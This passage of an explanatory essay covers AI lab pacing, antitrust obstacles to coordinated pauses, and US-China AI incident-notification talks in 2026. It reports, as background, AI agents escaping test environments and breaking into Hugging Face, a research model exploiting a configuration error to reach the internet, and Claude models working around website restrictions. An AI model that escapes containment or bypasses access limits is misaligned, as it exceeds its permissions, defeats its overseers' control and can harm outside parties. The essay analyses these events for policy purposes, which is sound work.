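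OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of the assessors chosen but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's 12 September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the Accord and didn't mention the pledge. So Anthropic's example had some effect on its main rival, though less than Altman had promised.

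Later in November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation by Congress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Labs would have to assess the risks of their models, submit them to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The fourth principle is a speed limit, meant to keep AI from taking over the work of building its own successors, and the fifth is pacing.

Most of this developed what Amodei had proposed in June and September. He also took a position on lawsuits that Bessent could largely accept. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that regulation should not weaken existing liability, and that a company shouldn't escape liability just by complying with AI legislation. Unlike Bessent, he denied that liability is enough by itself. On state laws, he wanted any federal bill to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling".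 That is hard to reconcile with the draft Anthropic had shared with congressional offices, which would have overridden some state safety laws. Mowshowitz, who had attacked the draft, strongly agreed with Amodei about both liability and state laws.

The speed limit included the number that was missing in September. Amodei uses "full recursive self-improvement" to mean models that build their successors, which then build theirs, without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it. Labs have used models for routine programming for years, so a ban on all AI help would make little sense. A law has to draw a line somewhere between that kind of help and full recursive self-improvement.

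Amodei suggests making labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The lab could still sell the new model and use it for safety research, so the rule would delay only the use of each model to speed up work on the next.

Anthropic adopted a much shorter version as a voluntary experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He supposes that once full recursive self-improvement takes off, Anthropic goes through six more generations of models before it can no longer stop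 them. The six waits would then total 84 days.

The same calculation with a wait of 60 to 90 days gives 360 to 540 days, near the lower end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei asked for in September. Both results are generous because they assume that progress stops completely during each wait, when a lab's researchers could keep working with the older models they already have.

Häggström's main objection is that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless OpenAI and the other competitors do the same. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, an essay by the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026), suggests one reason. CA23 thinks Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it can control and intends to pause there and use its lead to work on alignment, but CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. A company with a lead that short could lose it by waiting 60 days alone, but might keep it by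 waiting only 14.

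## Whether one company can slow down on its own

Anthropic will accept the longer wait only if its competitors do too, and Bessent was mocking this kind of attitude when he told worried executives to slow down. His retort is strong. No American law makes a company train a larger model this year or release one it has finished. Antitrust law doesn't prevent a company from slowing down on its own either. As Felstead explains, the main antitrust prohibition applies to agreements, and a company that acts alone hasn't made one.

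Shareholders might object, but courts rarely overrule directors who decide that a product needs more work. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit.

In his November essay, Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He doesn't claim that Anthropic is unable to stop, and he adds that the company has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. If that is true, it could presumably do so again.

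People who believe a warning also have more reason to act on it than people who don't. An airline that thought its planes had a one in ten chance of crashing would ground them at once, whatever other airlines planned to do. Critics of the July petition had already made Bessent's point. One of their complaints, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, was that the industry was asking Washington to stop work "it could theoretically stop itself". The newsletter found merit in the criticism.

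The complaint is a little unfair to most of the people who signed. Fortune (2026) names Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Neither runs the company they work for, though Amodei, who also signed, does run one.

### A race between two companies

The labs answer that the airline comparison leaves out competition. Grounding a plane protects its passengers, but a lab that stops work doesn't protect anyone from a model that another lab builds. Felstead quotes a June essay in which Anthropic argued that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society the wider deliberation it needs. Anthropic also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

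That warning assumes that the company slowing down is more careful than the ones catching up. Felstead notes that each lab may believe this about itself and so conclude that it should keep going, but they can't all be more careful than their rivals.

An example with invented numbers shows why careful people might still race. Companies A and B each choose whether to pace or race, and a higher number is better for the company that gets it.

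| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Racing therefore gives A one more point whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios applied to the labs' situation in July. If only A takes Bessent's advice, A gets 1 and B gets 4.

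Now suppose a company loses 2 points whenever it races. A company that races alone gets 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get by pacing. If both race, each gets nothing, and either could get 1 by pacing instead. Pacing is now the better choice whatever the other company does. Any loss above 1 point would have this effect, because without the loss, racing never gains a company more than 1 point over pacing.

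The cost of racing could be a fine for breaking a rule or damages awarded by a court. Bessent's argument about liability might therefore make his advice to slow down workable. If racing adds a 10% chance of an accident for which a court would award 20 points in damages, the expected cost is 2 points, which is enough to make both companies slow down.

But the judgment-proof problem applies here too. If each company has only 5 points to lose, its expected loss falls to half a point, and both race again. A company that doubts it would lose in court will also expect to pay less than the full 20 points.

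The example leaves out a lot, and some of the omissions support Bessent's criticism. A company that took Hubinger's estimate seriously would hardly value winning the race at 4, since the result might kill its own staff. But the same fear also makes pacing while the other company races a worse outcome. If B will build the dangerous model anyway, A's restraint removes only A's share of the danger. Someone who sincerely believes the warning can therefore keep racing if they think that share is small.

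The table may also understate the reward for pacing alone. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company's good practices attract recruits and customers, and competitors then copy those practices. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. If attracting recruits and customers raised the reward for pacing alone from 1 to more than 2, A should pace even while B races. Amodei thinks the method works best for the leading company, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

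The two companies in the table choose only once, while real labs release several models a year and can respond to each other. Suppose A and B both pace until one of them cheats, and both race from then on. The cheater gains one extra point in that round but gets 2 points instead of 3 in every later round. Cheating brings no expected gain if, after each round, there is at least an even chance of another.

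Repeated interaction could thus partly substitute for a law, provided that each company can see whether the other is also slowing down. Embedded evaluators would help them check. Recursive self-improvement weakens the incentive to cooperate, because a company that expects the next model to decide the race has no future cooperation to preserve.

More than two companies are also competing, and any one that refuses to slow down can draw the others back into racing. Some competitors are Chinese, so an American rule would not apply to them.

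### Why rivals can't simply agree

Since A and B both do better when both pace, the obvious remedy is a deal between them. But Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between businesses "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, meaning they don't consider the justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause looks a lot like one.

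Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a poor defence. Felstead cites *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, in which an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would produce worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the country, and the engineers couldn't argue that their profession was an exception.

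Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI labs, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers have to consider the years of litigation before a ruling. The law triples damages in antitrust cases, plaintiffs can bring class actions, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

He applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which an evaluator tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. They investigate the problem, reduce the danger, and resume work once the model meets a safety threshold set in advance.

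The legal risk is small if each lab decides for itself whether to stop, but large if the labs sign a contract. Felstead finds a middle version more defensible, in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, but a failed test at one company would still hold back another company's product. The firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating that make a pause work best are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. In the two-company example, a private penalty of 2 points for racing would solve the problem, but a court might well strike it down.

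In September, Amodei wrote that some of the coordination that would matter for pacing is "legally challenging" and "will require government support". The waiver he requested for safety conversations is the smallest form of that support. A promise by federal officials not to sue would help, but according to Felstead it wouldn't bind the states, so an agreement to slow down would probably need an act of Congress.

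The Justice Department and the FTC could help without Congress. Lawfare suggests that they issue guidance committing them to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. They have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several commenters asked for protection for AI safety work. Companies can also ask the agencies for an opinion on a particular plan, but Just Security notes that this often takes months.

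The simplest solution would be a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at the same danger threshold. Companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring, so the antitrust problem would mostly disappear, and the statute's penalties would discourage racing. But the administration has ruled out new federal rules, so Bessent's advice leaves each company to slow down alone and hope its rivals follow, a choice that earns only 1 point in the table.

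OpenAI was more optimistic about acting without Washington. In September it said it would develop voluntary standards with other labs "with or without government support", and would promote international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Altman had also raised the legally riskier idea of coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that he had discussed it at a staff meeting, and that getting the labs to agree might be difficult.

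### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI had already slowed down on its own by then. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research systems on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, and it reviewed the other jobs one by one.

In August OpenAI went further. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for good results. OpenAI spent the time strengthening its test environments and extending its monitoring, while smaller training runs continued. This is narrower than the pause in "frontier training efforts" that Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing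 Down Its AI Training*, which sounds like most of the company's research.

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the two weeks and gave no date for starting it. The company first wanted more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. It also kept many jobs involving Astra, its next major model, on hold until they met stricter security requirements.

OpenAI reported that all this came with "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that OpenAI didn't plan to pass the cost on to customers.

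According to the same report, Anthropic saw no need to slow down itself. In June it had said it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. OpenAI's pause was partial and no outsider had verified it, so Anthropic hadn't broken its word. Its position was still awkward, because its chief executive called for an industry-wide slowdown less than a month later.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost much by going first and stopping one kind of training for two weeks. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, the highest level of danger in its safety rules. By 11 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra, and Siddiqui reports that demand was so heavy that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

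The next pause was broader. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and closed the gap. Brockman signed the Accord in the middle of this pause, which ended the day before Bessent told Allen that the executives should slow down. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises the main points of OpenAI's account.

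During those days OpenAI also shelved the model Bessent mentioned to Allen. The company confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Nobody had ordered it to hold the model back, and no competitor had promised to do the same. By mid-November OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra, which it placed in its high-risk tier for AI self-improvement.

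Bessent was right that a lab can stop when it wants to, at least for a couple of weeks. OpenAI slowed down on its own repeatedly in three months. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all labs to pause training for six months, but no lab did.

The difference is probably that OpenAI had specific faults to repair in 2026. Its agents had broken into another company, and a later model had found a hole in the new defences. More escapes would have brought more lawsuits and worse publicity, so stopping until it had fixed the faults was in the company's own interest. California did sue in November over at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI's agents had escaped from test environments, and asked a court to order better safeguards. A lab with no recent incident to respond to has much less to gain from stopping.

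The pauses were also short compared with the time Amodei wants. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete by itself doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, even a complete halt of 25 days, about the length of the August and September pauses together, would set a lab back about 15% in task length. A one-year halt would mean missing three doublings, so the lab's AI could complete tasks only one eighth as long as it otherwise would have. OpenAI's willingness to accept the smaller loss is little evidence of whether any company would accept the larger one while its rivals kept working.

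### Anthropic's restriction and its releases

Anthropic's response to trouble in October was narrower than OpenAI's. Claude models had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions, both in tests and during staff use. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. KFBK News Radio (2026) reports in *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* that the models had targeted government websites, and that the company planned to improve monitoring and report more often on the models' behaviour.

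This was a sensible containment measure, since a copy of the web is easier to control than the real web. But a copy is probably also easier for a model to recognise, which may have made the tests less realistic. The restriction did not stop training or releases. On 9 November, about a month later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, its new top models.

The releases don't prove that Anthropic ignored its own advice. Pacing, as Amodei uses the word, allows new models, and the company might otherwise have released these sooner. But his promise is hard to check, because outsiders can't tell a deliberately delayed model from one released as fast as the company could build it. Embedded evaluators could show the difference if they saw the original schedule and could publish it. Without that, Anthropic's November releases are at best no evidence of a slower pace, and a rival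 deciding whether to slow down would have good reason to discount its assurances.

OpenAI has taken some steps towards making caution routine. On 7 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the need for AI as a defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Three weeks later OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal is based on the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which are organised arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

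By November OpenAI required a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before release to the public. OpenAI says that requiring stronger evidence slows its releases. Unlike the August and September pauses, this requirement doesn't expire when engineers fix a particular fault, so it is the best example so far of one company accepting a lasting delay. But OpenAI writes the standard and judges whether it has met it. The delay will also shrink if its models learn to do the testing faster, and the requirement doesn't limit how much more capable each new model can be than the last.

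## The race with China and the plan for incident warnings

A safety review that OpenAI sets for itself doesn't apply to a lab in Beijing, so the administration's main objection to a slowdown is that the United States "cannot lose our lead to the Chinese". Trump says slowing down would help China catch up, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system* (2026).

Beijing wasn't offering to slow down either. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop: U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China* that the Chinese Foreign Ministry pushed back against the American companies' calls in mid-September and warned against "fear-mongering". The warning closely resembles Bessent's complaint about alarmism, and the pushback gave Washington another reason to refuse.

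### How far behind China is

Bessent told Allen that many Chinese models were "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones, "without guardrails", and that anyone in the world could import them. He was talking about open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights so that others can run and alter them.

AI power has no agreed unit, so nobody can check his percentages. Researchers often measure the gap by how many months a Chinese model takes to match the best American score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

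Converting a seven-month lag into a percentage can give very different answers. Epoch combines many tests into one index, on which the best American models scored about 174 in November. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a seven-month lag is worth about 8 points. A Chinese model with that lag would score 166, or 95% of the leader's score. But the index, like the Celsius scale, has no natural zero, because Epoch set the scale by giving chosen scores to two older models. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the gap would still be 8 points, but the Chinese model would have 89% of the leader's score.

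METR's measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete by itself, does have a natural zero. If that length doubles every four months, a model seven months behind can complete tasks only about 30% as long as the leader's. Bessent's figure is a reasonable way to say that China is close behind, but it doesn't support any exact conclusion.

Epoch's average also predates most of the models in this story, and it compares released models. American labs have stronger unreleased ones, so their real lead could be longer.

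The gap in computing power looks much wider. In November Epoch estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. This compares only two sites, so it is a rough guide to the gap between the countries. Bessent said the same month that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

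A country can be far behind in computing power but fairly close in test scores, partly because scores rise slowly as computing power grows. A lab can also save effort through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused Moonshot of doing this in July. He said the Beijing company had targeted Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, on a large scale. The accusation comes from a rival government, but if true, it would help explain why the gap in test scores is so small.

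A shortage of computing power could matter more as recursive self-improvement advances. A lab that uses AI agents as researchers can run more agents and more experiments if it has more chips. The American lead could then grow even if Chinese engineers are just as good.

Some evidence supports Bessent's claim about guardrails. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing office, reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The test is more than a year old and covered one Chinese company, so it doesn't show that all Chinese models lack guardrails today.

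The complaint is awkward for Bessent because he also wants more American open-source models, and a skilled user can remove the safeguards from those too once the weights are public.

### What a slowdown would do to the lead

Bessent thinks the rivalry with China rules out a general slowdown. Simple arithmetic supports him if the slowdown is long and China doesn't join it. Amodei wanted an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability. If Chinese labs are seven months behind and keep up their present speed, a one-year American delay would let them reach that level five months before the Americans.

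Shorter delays are much less dangerous. One wait of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposed in November, would use up less than half of a seven-month lead, but repeating it for every generation of models could use up all of it. OpenAI's pauses in August and September totaled about 25 days, roughly an eighth of the lead.

These figures assume that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Kratsios is right about distillation, it partly does, and slower American progress would leave Chinese labs with less to copy. Copying would also be a poor way for them to overtake American models, even if it brought them close. A one-year delay would therefore probably reduce the American lead by less than the figures suggest, though it is hard to say how much less.

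Amodei wants to keep American export controls on advanced chips, so that the US can slow down without losing its lead, and to negotiate with Beijing at the same time. He has defended the controls since at least January 2025, when he published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. In the one-year example, the controls would have to add five months to China's lag just to leave the two countries level, and nobody has shown that they would.

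The administration was already tightening these controls. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that China had ordered few of them. He and Amodei both want China to stay behind, but Amodei would give up part of that lead to make time for safety work, while Bessent wants to keep all of it.

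Bessent's best reason for keeping the American labs' technological lead is cyber defence. He told CNBC on 20 November that the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. This makes sense for software flaws, because a bank with access to the better model can find and repair a weakness before an attacker with the weaker model finds it.

A lead over China is much less useful for preventing loss of control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an American lab, and a bigger lead would not have stopped them. If the race pushes labs to test in a hurry, as OpenAI's executives reportedly did, protecting the lead could make such an accident more likely. The China argument is therefore a strong reason to oppose a long slowdown by the United States alone, but a poor reason to reject audits or better-sealed test environments, which take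 little time compared with the lead.

### From "shared risks" to an agreed channel

Bessent rejected a slowdown but was willing to talk to Beijing. On 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay, he told Curi and Caputo that the United States was "open to discussions on avoiding shared risks". He expected the talks to cover both open-weight models and closed ones, whose weights companies do not release. The Treasury Secretary came to negotiate about AI safety because, a senior official explained, he and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, were "the point guys on China".

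Bessent and Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters. The bank lent the space because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of the area, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. After the talks, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security.

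He described it as a channel for communication rather than a treaty. Greer said the talks had excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen that subject. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed they had covered AI, but China did not say that day whether it accepted the proposal.

China accepted within the week. Xi Jinping's state visit ran from Wednesday 23 to Friday 25 September, and the White House published its fact sheet late that Friday night. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the nearly identical passages on AI from the American and Chinese statements. Both countries agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

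The U.S. and Chinese accounts use different names for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese government's statement and Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) both call it AI. The difference is minor, but two governments that can't agree on a name for the technology may also struggle to agree on what counts as an incident.

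Trump was less enthusiastic than Bessent. He had said he didn't want an AI safety deal with China, and he regards beating China as what matters most in AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that around the time of the September summit he was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He may not have seen the channel as a safety deal, since it doesn't require either country to change how it builds AI. Xi was more measured about the danger, saying AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

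The Axios interview confused the order of events. Brown wrote on 3 October that Bessent "plans to propose" a notification process and that he thought Beijing would agree. But two weeks earlier ABC News had carried an Associated Press report that the United States had already proposed one, and both governments had since announced an agreement to set up a channel.

The earlier date is right. The United States made the proposal on 20 September, and China had agreed in principle by 26 September, when its government confirmed the deal. Brown also reports that Bessent and He had discussed a proposal for such a channel before the state visit. Bessent may have been telling Allen about the next step, because the September statements didn't cover which incidents would count or what each side would report, and somebody still had to propose those rules. Brown doesn't explain the difference, and Axios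 may also have described an old proposal as a new one.

### The Kimi incident

Bessent told Axios that his talks with He had covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by terrorists or other non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks. Bessent thought Beijing had become more interested because it "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are". His example was Kimi, Moonshot's model, which he said had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic.

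The allegation behind this is about what companies did, not about Kimi escaping and leaking secrets. In a 154-page report published on 10 September, Anthropic said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had been routing sensitive user data to its Claude models. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that China's internet regulator then began investigating both companies. If Anthropic is right, Chinese services sent some of their users' information to an American company without the users' knowledge.

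Anthropic competes with both companies, so it stands to benefit from the allegation, but the regulator evidently took it seriously. The report appeared ten days before the New York talks, and Bessent could well be right that it helped get Beijing's attention.

He draws an odd lesson from it, though. The affair shows that a popular AI service can leak state or personal secrets, which would worry any government, but it provides little evidence of how powerful Chinese open models are. If a Chinese company was relying on Claude's answers, its own model was probably weaker at those tasks. And someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer doesn't have to send data to Moonshot or Anthropic.

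Beijing has other fears about AI that Washington doesn't share. Brown mentions that China's spy chief warned in September that hostile forces could use AI for "cognitive" warfare against the government and threaten political stability. Chinese officials might therefore want to report a flood of AI-written criticism of the Communist Party as an incident, though American officials would regard much of it as ordinary speech. The two governments can agree more easily on escaped agents and biological weapons, because neither wants them.

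### The Shenzhen meeting and what exists now

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two countries had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The exchange could be more useful than the channel, because a good test can prevent an incident. It is also harder, since a detailed test for dangerous abilities can reveal what a country's best models can do.

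Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but doesn't list them. The agreement is a warmer position than Trump's in September. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with strong interest, without defining it.

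Bessent was more specific on CNBC the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip and said that competition over AI would not affect it.

The agreement builds on one from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more decisions but is much vaguer. A commander is involved in a decision whether they examine each target or approve a list of a thousand chosen by software. AsiaOne reports the Shenzhen commitment only as Bessent described it on television and quotes no written text. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in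 charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the commitment would work.

The military agreement is also separate from the incident notification system. The agreement concerns what armed forces do on purpose, while the notification system is for warning the other country when something has gone wrong, such as a lab accident like the one at OpenAI.

As of early December, the United States and China have publicly agreed to create a channel and a dialogue to work out the details. AsiaOne's and BigGo Finance's accounts of the Shenzhen meeting don't describe a channel in operation, and on 10 November Bessent still spoke of an agreement "to establish" one. Neither government has published a threshold for reporting an incident, a deadline, or the name of the office that would receive reports. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

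### Whether the channel is a solution

Suppose AI agents escape from an American lab and shut down part of a Chinese port. Chinese engineers trace the attack to computers in the United States but can't tell whether it was an accident or an act of war. If the two governments had a working channel, an American official could say within the hour that a test had gone wrong, describe how the agents behave, and help China block them. China's leaders might still be furious, but they would have less reason to strike back.

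This benefit is why some people compare the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Its weakness is that the other side has to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister and Beijing declined.

The official in Washington also can't report an escape until the lab discloses it. Some states require labs to report serious incidents, but no general federal law does, and neither does the Accord. According to Yudkowsky and his co-authors, agents first escaped inside OpenAI in May and the public heard nothing until July. With a delay like that, the American official would have had nothing to report while the port was closed. A federal duty to report incidents quickly would fix much of this, but Trump has ruled out that kind of new federal rule.

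If any practical proposal counts as a solution, the incident channel is one, and Bessent deserves credit for getting China to agree to it in less than a week. But Amodei's proposals also count by that standard, and such a channel would fit well into his third step, which includes agreements with Beijing that serve everyone's interest.

The channel can't make an AI system safer. It would help only after something had gone wrong, and only if people could still contain the damage. A warning from one government to the other might achieve nothing against the extinction that Hubinger was worried about. Bessent's argument about liability has the same limit, since it is also strongest for disasters that the country survives.

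The proposal is better evidence of what Bessent believes. He could have limited the talks to hackers and terrorists, which would have fitted Trump's talk of catching people who misuse AI. Bessent says his talks with He also covered uncontrolled agents, the central danger in Amodei's essay. An official who thought the whole subject was a hoax would have had little reason to raise it with his country's main rival days before a summit with plenty of trade business to settle.

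That doesn't mean he thinks the danger is as large as Amodei or Hubinger described. The channel takes almost no effort, so it would be worth having even if the chance of a serious incident were very small. A long slowdown would require large sacrifices, so a person would support one only if they thought a catastrophe was fairly likely or China was far enough behind to make slowing down fairly safe. Bessent's choices suggest that he believes AI agents could cause an international crisis, but would still rather prepare for one than give up any of the American lead to prevent it.
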